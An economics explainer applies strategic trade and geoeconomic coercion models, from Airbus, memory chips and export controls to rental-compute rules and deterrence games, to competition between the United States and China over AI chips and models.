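This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 108 by paying the subsidy if the other pays nothing, and 72 if the other pays too, yet both would be better off if neither paid than if both did. Letting governments choose any amount changes little, because a country whose rival pays nothing gains only another 4.5 by raising its subsidy from 18 to 22.5.

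If both governments set subsidies every year, and each would respond to a breach by subsidising permanently, restraint is worth keeping at any discount factor above about 0.31. That is a low threshold, but it assumes that each government can see what the other pays. Cheap loans, land and electricity are harder to count than a payment per chip. Brander and Spencer expected that international rules against subsidies would need regular reinforcement, because each exporter has a reason to cheat.

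Buyers benefit from the contest. In the example, subsidies on both sides raise the importing country's gain from 1,800 to 2,592. This increase of 792 is more than the 504 that the two exporting countries lose together. The exporting countries would do best by jointly taxing their exports at 22.5 a unit, which would raise the price and give each of them 1,012.5. The importing government can also respond with a tariff. In a similar example, Brander and Spencer found that its best tariff equals the sum of the two subsidies.

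### Reasons to doubt the advice

The result depends on how the firms compete. Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, showed that if firms set prices instead of quantities, the best policy is generally an export tax.

Suppose the two firms' products differ slightly, and each firm sells 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With a unit cost of 10, both charge 40 and earn 1,800. If country 1 gives firm 1 a subsidy of 4 a unit, firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 cuts its own in response, and country 1's gain, after subtracting the subsidy, falls to 1,776. A tax of 4 a unit instead raises both prices and increases country 1's gain, including the tax revenue, to 1,808, while firm 2 earns even more, 1,865. When firms choose quantities, a rival responds to a more aggressive competitor by producing less, but when they choose prices, it responds by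 cutting its own price.

Bian, Head and Orr point out that it is not obvious whether companies in a given industry compete on quantity or on price. Chip manufacturing is probably closer to competition on quantity, because a foundry must choose its capacity years before it negotiates prices. Companies that sell access to AI models can change their prices overnight, so a subsidy to them is more likely to start a price war.

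A government also needs to know demand and costs fairly well. In the first example, a subsidy of 45 per unit, twice the best level, cancels the whole gain, and a larger one leaves the country worse off than no subsidy would. Firms know their costs better than officials do and have good reason to exaggerate how much help they need. Spencer and Brander conceded that real governments lack the information and single-mindedness for such finely tuned policies.

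The taxes that fund a subsidy can also cause losses by discouraging work or investment. At the best subsidy of 22.5, taxpayers pay 1,012.5 to produce a national gain of 112.5, so the subsidy does more harm than good if these losses exceed about 11 cents per dollar collected. A smaller subsidy could still produce a net gain, but none would if the losses exceeded 33 cents per dollar.

Brander and Spencer also noted that the case for a subsidy weakens if a country has several firms in the industry, since they already compete with one another. It may also weaken if the country has other industries of the same kind. Dixit and Grossman, in *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, studied the case in which such industries all need the same scarce input. For example, a subsidy that helps a chip designer hire engineers makes engineers more expensive for everyone else.

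### Airbus

In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the entire cost of developing a European wide-body jet, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Airbus delivered the first A300 in 1974, and Boeing's competing 767 followed in 1982. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, simulated this rivalry and compared it with a market without Airbus.

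In the model, each company spends $1.5 billion to start up, and its production costs fall by 0.2% for every 1% it adds to the number of planes it has built. The model matches actual sales only if Airbus's costs are set about 17% above Boeing's for the same output. The table shows the main result in billions of 1974 dollars, with future gains and losses discounted at 5% a year.

| | Gain to consumers | Loss to taxpayers or Boeing | Net effect |
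|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |

The subsidy cut Boeing's profit from $6.3 billion to $1.0 billion but did not keep it out of the market. Europe gained nothing from Boeing's lower profit, because Airbus lost money too. Europe's benefit came from cheaper aircraft, which the basic Brander-Spencer model leaves out, and this almost exactly offset the cost of the subsidy. Europe came out about $0.5 billion ahead at a discount rate of 3% and $0.9 billion behind at 10%, and it did much better if airlines' demand responded less to price. The United States lost in every version where airlines could delay their purchases, which Baldwin and Krugman thought was the more realistic assumption.

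Richard Harris, an economist who commented on the study, objected that its estimate of the subsidy came from its own model instead of from measurement. He also pointed out that the model included no subsidy for Boeing, although many people outside the United States believed that American defence contracts helped pay for Boeing's civilian research.

Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, put European support for Airbus since 1970 at $11 billion to $12 billion or more. He argued that government money had made it credible that Airbus, the newcomer, would stay in the market even if it lost money, so Boeing had nothing to gain from a price war meant to drive it out. But his simulations, which covered the whole range of aircraft, did not support Airbus's claim that it would become profitable once it could offer a complete range.

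Airbus became a global leader, which makes the subsidies look better than the 1988 study of a single aircraft suggested. Its success doesn't prove that the subsidies were worth the money, because Europe might have earned more by spending it elsewhere. Works in Progress mostly credits the company's focus on what airlines wanted, and many subsidised projects have lacked that focus.

### Memory chips

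A government can also help its firms by protecting their home market. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, examined the 16K memory chip, the first chip Japan exported on a large scale. Japan did not pay large subsidies, but its big electronics companies both made and bought chips, and American firms accused them of shutting out foreign suppliers with the government's encouragement. Baldwin and Krugman could not establish whether this was true, but they estimated that something was limiting American sales in Japan as much as a 26% tariff would have.

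When a company begins making a new chip, often 95% of the output doesn't work, and the share of good chips rises as engineers correct hundreds of details. A company with a protected home market makes more chips, learns faster and can then compete abroad. In the simulation, this effect determined whether Japanese firms entered the market. Without the barrier protecting Japan's market, none found it worthwhile, although their costs would have been only about 6% higher than those of American firms at the same output.

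Protection still made Japan slightly poorer. With open markets, the average price would have fallen from $1.47 to $1.30 in the United States and $1.37 in Japan, and Japan's welfare would have been about 6% higher. Japanese buyers paid for the protection, and Japanese firms earned no profit to offset this. However, the model assumes zero profits and treats each generation of chips separately. Some in the industry believed that a company had to make 16K chips to succeed with the 64K generation, which Japan came to dominate. If they were right, the simulation left out part of the benefit, which came later.

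Baldwin and Krugman also cautioned that they may have overestimated the advantage of large scale. To explain why so many firms survived, they had to assume that chipmakers competed much less fiercely than in the standard model.

### Who is paying for chips and data centres

Most of the money going into AI infrastructure is private, as the figures that Chan gives for the two largest powers show.

| Investor | Amount | Period | Source of money |
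|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | Planned for 2026 | Private |
| Microsoft alone | About $80 billion | 2025 | Private |
| Alibaba | Over $53 billion | Planned over three years | Private |
| China's national venture capital fund | $138 billion | Total size of the fund | State-led |

The four American companies plan to spend in one year nearly five times the total in the Chinese fund, and AI is only one of the fund's targets. But these plans are not yet commitments in Dixit's sense, because the companies can cancel orders if revenue disappoints. A rival should therefore count only what they have already built.

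The American companies are mainly competing with one another. Their spending may discourage smaller rivals, but there is little sign that it is meant to make China give up. Federal support for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022 also fits the Brander-Spencer model poorly. In the model, a subsidy benefits the home country by raising its own firm's profit. But one of the Act's main purposes is to secure a supply of chips if war or blockade cuts off Taiwan, and some of the money goes to TSMC, whose profits belong largely to foreign shareholders. The model also doesn't cover whether cheaper compute leads laboratories to take more risks with safety.

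The European Union's position is more like that of the governments behind Airbus, since it is helping newcomers to compete with established foreign firms. The comparison is reasonable for factories that European companies own. It is weaker for data centres, because Europe has no maker of AI chips on the scale of Nvidia, and part of any subsidy to a data centre would pay for American chips. The Gulf states also depend on American chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia invest early in data centres through state-owned companies, but they can't commit American suppliers, because the US government can refuse to license the chips.

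China has used more of the tools in these models. Chan reports that Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier and NAURA receive government support, and that Chinese foundries aim to produce five times as many advanced chips within one to two years. But China's aim is largely to escape foreign pressure, so American capacity is unlikely to deter it. In the earlier example with an entry cost of 800, the newcomer stayed out because it would have lost 16. A government that valued having its own chipmaker at more than 16 would cover that loss, and the established firm's investment would not keep the newcomer out. Huawei is still expanding even though Nvidia makes far more AI chips, and Chan puts expected output of Huawei's latest chip at 750,000 for 2026.

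### Learning and the risk of building too early

American export controls may be helping Chinese chipmakers much as Japan's closed market helped its memory firms. The controls keep out Nvidia's best products, leaving Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives to domestic chips. Each order gives Huawei and its foundries more practice. Chan adds that Chinese AI laboratories now work with the chipmakers to make their software and hardware fit together.

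The comparison is limited because Japanese firms were close to their American rivals in cost and could buy good equipment, whereas China cannot buy EUV machines and its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Practice can improve yields on older machines but may not close a gap this large. Meanwhile, Chinese AI developers bear the cost, as Japanese chip buyers did.

A company can learn by building early, but it also has a reason to wait because its chips will become obsolete. The 16K chip overtook the previous generation in effective output in 1978 and was overtaken by the next in 1981. Over those years its average price fell from $8.53 to $2.06. Prices can also collapse without a new generation, as in 1985, when memory prices fell by as much as 90%. A company that had built too much could do little except keep selling, because it had already paid for its factories.

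An early investment also deters rivals less as its equipment becomes obsolete. In the earlier example, the established firm kept out a newcomer that faced an entry cost of 800. If the newcomer waits for a new generation of equipment that lets it make equivalent chips for 5 each instead of 10, it can enter and earn about 982 against the established firm's old capacity, enough to cover the entry cost. The early investment therefore prevents competition for a few years at most, and the established firm has to spend again to keep its position.

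AI chips such as the H200 become outdated quickly. A data centre's building and power supply should remain useful through several generations of chips, as should much of the knowledge engineers gain by running a factory. A government that wants its early spending to influence a rival for a decade would do better to pay for these than to stockpile chips.

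## Economic threats, choke points and the responses they provoke

A country that dominates a market can threaten to cut off foreign customers who depend on it. Economists have modeled how much a country can extract with such a threat and why customers pay for substitutes they may never use. These models fit the American controls on AI chips less well, because the United States has mostly not offered to lift the controls in return for anything.

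### How much a threat can extract

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to make a foreign government or firm do something costly that it would not otherwise do. The target can always refuse, so it complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing would. Economists call this condition the participation constraint, and they call what the target would get by refusing its outside option.

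Suppose a country earns 100 a year from an industry that relies on foreign chips, and would earn 70 if the supplier cut it off. The supplier's government can demand anything that costs the country up to 30, such as a payment, a ban on trade with a third country or a vote at the United Nations. If the demand costs more, the country does better to refuse. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) shows that the government's best demand takes the full 30, which leaves the country no better off than if it had refused.

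The country can protect itself in advance by developing its own chips. If it spends 8 on this, and this raises what it would earn after a cut-off to 90, the supplier's government can demand only 10. The country ends up with 90 − 8 = 82 instead of 70, even if it keeps buying the better foreign chips and never uses its own. It would gain from spending anything less than 20 on this protection.

The supplier's government loses 20 and the country gains 12, so 8 is wasted. The supplier's government could avoid this by promising never to demand more than, say, 15. The country would then keep 85 without developing anything.

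| | Target gets | Supplier's government gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutes, largest possible demand | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Substitutes, largest possible demand | 82 | 10 | 92 |
| No substitutes, demand limited to 15 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Any limit on the supplier's demand between 10 and 18 would make both sides better off than if the target developed substitutes. For this reason, Clayton and colleagues argue that powerful states can gain by binding themselves to international rules, and they interpret the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund partly as such promises. But the promise has to be credible, because once the target has decided not to develop substitutes, the supplier's government would like to raise its demand to 30.

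These numbers assume that the supplier's government can make a final offer and knows exactly what the country would lose. If the two sides split the gap evenly instead, the country would get 85 without substitutes and 87 with them, so it would gain much less from developing them. Carrying out the threat would hurt the supplier's own firms, but Clayton and colleagues point out that a state with many targets has a reason to follow through, because the others would otherwise expect it to back down with them too.

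### Why nearly complete control matters

Clayton and colleagues also derive a formula for the damage from a cut-off. Let Ω be the share of a country's spending on inputs that goes to the goods it would lose. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily it can replace one input with another, and let β measure how fast output grows as inputs increase. If σ is above 1, output after the cut-off is this fraction of its earlier level:

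(1 − Ω)^(β/(σ − 1))

The table uses illustrative values of 0.9 for β and 4 for σ.

| Share of inputs cut off | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 75% |

Increasing the share of inputs lost from 95% to 99% does about as much damage as increasing it from 85% to 95%. If the inputs were harder to replace (σ = 2), losing 85% of them would already reduce output by 82%.

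Clayton and colleagues argue that a medium-sized country can withstand much of a dominant power's pressure if it has access to a rival provider with just 10% of the market. They give the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western governments imposed sanctions in 2014. This helps explain why the much broader sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

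The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet the extra demand without raising their prices. That is unrealistic for chips, because a foundry takes years to expand. A supplier with 10% of the chip market would offer much less protection at first than a payment system with the same market share, which can add users quickly.

A state can make a threat stronger by combining it with others. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) calls this a joint threat, in which a foreign firm that breaks one agreement loses access to several things at once, such as American chips and the dollar payment system. The paper's model also explains why a government may ask for something the target can give up with little loss. For example, when Washington pressed European companies to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment, each company that agreed made the technology less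 attractive to others, including some that Washington could not pressure directly.

### How self-protection can fragment trade

When a system becomes more valuable as more countries use it, developing substitutes for it can make sense for each country and still harm them all. Payment systems work this way, and so do the software tools for programming AI chips, because developers prefer tools that many others already use.

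Suppose a shared system is worth 100 to each of three countries if all of them use it, 90 if two do and 80 if only one does. The state that controls it makes demands that reduce this value by 30 for each user. The three countries could build national alternatives worth 72, 65 and 55. At first each gets 70 from the shared system, so only the country with the best alternative leaves. Its departure reduces what the other two get to 60, so the country with an alternative worth 65 leaves too. The last country would then get 50 from the shared system, so it leaves for its alternative worth 55.

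Together, the three countries go from 210 to 192, and the controlling state loses all 90 it was collecting. If it had demanded nothing, each country would have kept 100. Clayton and colleagues call this process a "fragmentation doom loop". Each government counts the benefit of its own independence but ignores the loss its departure causes to the countries that stay. In the example, the controlling state could have stopped the process by lowering its demands early, if the other countries believed it would keep them low.

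A June 2026 dispute over access to American AI models shows how such a process could start. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The department later reversed the order.

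The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a new model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Anyone could download it and run it on their own hardware, so no government could later cut off access. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the order can have affected only its timing and marketing. Still, the order gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, keep downloadable models in reserve and pool resources with their neighbours, because few could afford to train leading models themselves.

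### Threat or denial

A state that makes a threat wants to change what the target does, so it would rather not carry the threat out. A state can also withhold goods to slow a rival down, whatever the rival does. This is denial, and it succeeds only if the rival goes without the goods. One way to tell a threat from denial is to ask what the target would have to do to get the goods back.

In the earlier example, a country that faces denial gets 70 if it does nothing and 82 if it spends 8 on substitutes. It gets the same amounts when the supplier's government threatens a cut-off and demands as much as possible, so it has the same reason to develop substitutes. The supplier's government is much worse off under denial, because it gives up the sales and receives no concessions. Denial makes sense only if that government values the rival's loss for its own sake.

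A state that practises denial therefore also has a reason to make substitutes more expensive. If it withholds chipmaking machines as well as chips, and this raises the cost of substitutes from 8 to 25, the target would do better to go without substitutes, because they would cost more than the 20 it would gain from them.

The American export controls began as an attempt to deny China advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage", and named no concession that would end them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise says the Trump administration's strategy is to deny powerful computing to strategic rivals.

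The controls have since become partly a bargaining tool. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that after the October 2025 truce, the two governments tacitly understood that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. Washington could therefore use the threat of new restrictions as leverage, while the existing ones still served to deny China technology. The reversals over the H20 and H200 chips made it even harder to tell which purpose the controls served.

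Using export controls to deny a rival chips conflicts with using them to win concessions, because denial works best when concessions cannot get the controls lifted, and a threat works only when they can. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions over them. If it expects them to loosen from time to time, Chinese companies can stockpile chips whenever they do. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

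### The controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the department tightened the rules and extended them to companies in other countries with headquarters in China, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid them by taking delivery in Singapore.

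The December 2024 rule targeted what China needed to make its own AI chips. It covered high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment and software, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for companies that make and package chips for others.

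Also in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips and some AI models worldwide. It exempted 18 allies and partners and capped sales to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). For the capped countries, the rule was closer to a threat than a denial of access, because they could hope for better access by cooperating with Washington.

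The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. At the same time, it warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Such a warning reduces the market for China's substitutes as well as its supply of American chips.

If ASML or Tokyo Electron had kept selling China the chipmaking machines that American firms no longer could, US export controls would have cost American toolmakers revenue without holding China back much. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls in early 2023, and both introduced their own licensing rules that year. The Dutch rules covered the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older technology that Chinese foundries use in place of extreme ultraviolet (EUV).

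The December 2024 rule extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment but exempted both countries. This gave the two governments a reason to keep their rules close to the American ones, since they might otherwise lose control over their own companies' exports. Clayton and colleagues observe that a dominant state often uses threats to hold together the coalition that carries out its threats against others.

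### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in another country, most often in Southeast Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had barred selling chips to third countries "for" Chinese entities but had not said clearly whether this covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited renting to a Chinese company that is a data centre's main user.

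The new rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, would provide. Computing power is added up across linked data centres. The seller has to check who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

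The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which smugglers might use as transit points. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the seller reports its shipments monthly. Finally, the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. TSMC and Samsung began pausing some shipments to Chinese customers, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

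The rule has several gaps. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and they need no licence for computing used only to recommend content. The largest operator in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. That company could say that much of its use is for recommending videos. Middlemen may also try to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, where the rule applies but BIS has to identify the real customer.

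BIS will review licence applications case by case and has not said what factors it will consider. Existing providers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. It reports that a week after the rule's release, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

### Where China's computing power comes from

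The rule could matter a great deal because China relies heavily on American chips that it does not legally own. The table shows the Institute for Progress's estimates from before the rule, as reported by Hindustan Times, The Business Times and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
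| Total, in H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented abroad, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Share rented abroad | Nearly a quarter | Nearly a third |
| Share smuggled | About a fifth | 7% |

Chips designed in the United States would have provided about 65% of the 2027 total. ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 is similar, with a fifth of all Chinese compute rented abroad. The share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for compute that can train the most advanced models. Rented chips matter more for training because they are in larger clusters.

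None of these figures is precise. In April 2026, ChinaTalk made two separate estimates of China's total compute, one from the supply of chips and one from the compute Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that they are reliable only to within a factor of ten.

Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, based on evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and of vendors selling them in China. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000. The total depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI thinks investigators may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of it. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server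 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's remaining source of AI chips is its own production. Huawei's latest Ascend chip has about half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Export controls on chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason. Without EUV lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

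Memory is the more urgent problem. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, it might produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Smuggled memory would help, but even ten times the expected domestic supply in 2028 would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's total.

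### Did the controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. US export controls seem to have held back China's hardware much more than its models. Chinese developers compensated partly by making their models more efficient, as BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, notes. American companies also accuse some Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

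Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired because three years of restrictions did not open a lasting gap and may have forced China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. They add that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on the routing platform OpenRouter in 2026, up from less than 2% in late 2024. But many customers choose these models because they are cheap, so the figure is weak evidence about the technological gap.

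The narrowing gap is also weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because Chinese developers were still using American chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled these chips, so China's progress may show how badly the controls leaked.

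Companies' own statements provide better evidence that controls encourage substitutes. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing their research and development at home. The extra research may not produce competitive chips. Beijing had also been funding a domestic chip industry for years before the October 2022 controls, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

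The rule on renting is a new test of both views, and early signs support each of them. According to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money to domestic chips, including their own designs. But SMIC cannot expand fast enough to replace the chips they are losing, and Tencent's total spending will probably be lower in 2027 than in 2026.

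Market shares can be misleading. Huawei's share of China's AI processor market roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But if foreign chips disappear from the market, the domestic share can rise to 90% even though Chinese developers have less computing power than they would have had with imports.

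Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the release may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. American companies were making distillation harder at the same time, so the renting rule may not be the only cause of the delays.

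ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops will put China's most advanced computing capacity slightly more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. It puts the likely delay at about six months. The resulting delay in models may be shorter, because followers can copy what leaders have discovered.

The evidence so far suggests that the export controls slowed China's hardware development and also gave it stronger reasons to make its own hardware. The slowdown looks like the larger effect this decade, mainly because the controls cover chipmaking machines and memory as well as finished chips. If Chinese toolmakers learned to make good enough machines, substitutes would become much cheaper to develop and the controls would lose most of their effect.

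### How China favours its own chips and tools

Beijing has gone beyond subsidies and restricted its own companies' access to foreign chips, including the H20 and H200, even when Washington was willing to sell them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In December, Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers under an unpublished requirement.

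In the earlier example, the country gave up 8 to improve its position if the supplier cut it off. Chinese AI developers make a similar sacrifice when they have to use worse chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not racing to improve its models above all else, because if it were, it would not refuse the better chip. That is a reasonable inference about 2026, but a government that expected a long race might also accept slower progress early on to avoid depending on its rival later.

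The policy may be starting to work in software. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's latest chips. If other developers adopt it, Huawei's chips will become more useful to all of them. But this code is for running finished models, and developers have found it harder to replace Nvidia's chips in training.

### American support for rare earths

China puts the same kind of pressure on the United States through rare-earth magnets, where its control is nearly complete. Because the damage a supplier can do rises so steeply as its control nears 100%, the United States could greatly weaken a Chinese threat without matching China's output. It needs enough capacity outside China to supply the most important uses, such as weapons and chipmaking equipment.

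A private company has little reason to build rare-earth capacity outside China, because Chinese producers can cut prices until it fails. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and became its largest shareholder. The department also guaranteed the company a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram, nearly twice the market price, for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. It promised to ensure that a new factory would have buyers for all its magnets for ten years.

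The guarantee makes it pointless for Chinese producers to undercut MP Materials, since the government pays the difference. Klepper thought European money played the same role for Airbus. But the new factory was not due to open until 2028, so the United States remained exposed until then. Like China's chip policy, the guarantee makes buyers or taxpayers pay extra every year for protection against a cut-off that may never happen.

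### China's draft controls on AI technology

China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to letting foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and other open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

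Until a final list takes effect, companies must register in advance any exports of technologies on the draft list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials would learn from the registrations who depends on Chinese technology, which they would need to know before making a threat.

Controls on access to Chinese AI models would give Beijing little leverage over the United States, whose own models are better. They could matter more to countries that have built national systems on Chinese models, as Singapore has done with Alibaba's Qwen. But users there could keep the versions they had already downloaded, so Beijing could withhold only later improvements.

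The list could work better as denial, by keeping Chinese companies from moving their most advanced methods abroad. But Chinese models have spread largely because anyone can download and adapt them without permission. If Beijing used the controls widely, it would give foreign developers the same reason to look elsewhere that Washington gave them in June.

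## Retaliation and why it is often delayed

The prospect of retaliation can be enough to stop a government from tightening an export control. But retaliation often comes late, and sometimes it never comes. After the American chip rule of November 2026, Beijing warned of countermeasures and then, a week later, extended the pause on its own minerals ban. Game theorists use repeated games, in which the same players interact many times, to work out how the threat of punishment keeps rivals cooperating and how long punishment can be delayed before the threat stops working.

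### How punishment sustains cooperation

Suppose two states have an understanding about trade, and the choice to keep or break it is another prisoner's dilemma. In each period, each state gets 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0.

The grim trigger is the strategy from the earlier example of yearly AI restraint: cooperate until the other side defects, then never cooperate again. Let δ be the discount factor. Cooperating for ever against this strategy is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when

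3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, so a state will cheat if it values the next period at less than half of this one.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy, in which a state cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other side did in the previous period. A rival can therefore defect once, accept one round of punishment and go back to cooperating, which gives it 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. The rival gains nothing from this if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which requires a discount factor δ of at least two thirds.

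Tit-for-tat deters only states that are more patient than the grim trigger requires, but it recovers better from mistakes. One misread customs delay would end cooperation for good under the grim trigger, whereas under tit-for-tat the two states would take turns retaliating, with an average payoff of 2.5 each, until one of them let an offence pass.

A patient victim would rather forgive at once than retaliate, because retaliating gives it 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while forgiving gives it 3 every round. Forgiving is better when δ is above two thirds, so a victim patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would not want to carry out the threat to retaliate. The threat becomes credible if the offender accepts one round of punishment without hitting back, because the victim then gets 5 for punishing and both sides return to 3.

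Many other arrangements can also last. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1 here. Suppose one state breaks the understanding every fourth period and the other puts up with it. The cheat averages 3.5 and the victim 2.25. A patient victim would accept this if the alternative were a complete breakdown. Because so many outcomes are equilibria, including permanent mutual defection, the theorem can't be used to predict how well two states will keep a bargain.

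### How much delay a threat can survive

In these examples the punishment starts one period after the offence. Suppose instead that it takes effect only after four periods. The cheat then gets 5 four times before its payoff drops to 1. Multiplied by 1 − δ as before, the value of cheating is 5(1 − δ⁴) + δ⁴, so cooperation survives when

3 ≥ 5 − 4δ⁴

This means that δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, and δ at least 0.84. The same calculation for other delays gives these thresholds:

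| Periods before the punishment takes effect | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

A delay of a few months weakens deterrence much less than a delay of several years. If punishment comes after six months, a government needs to value next year only 25% as much as this year to be deterred. If it comes after four years, the government needs to value next year 84% as much.

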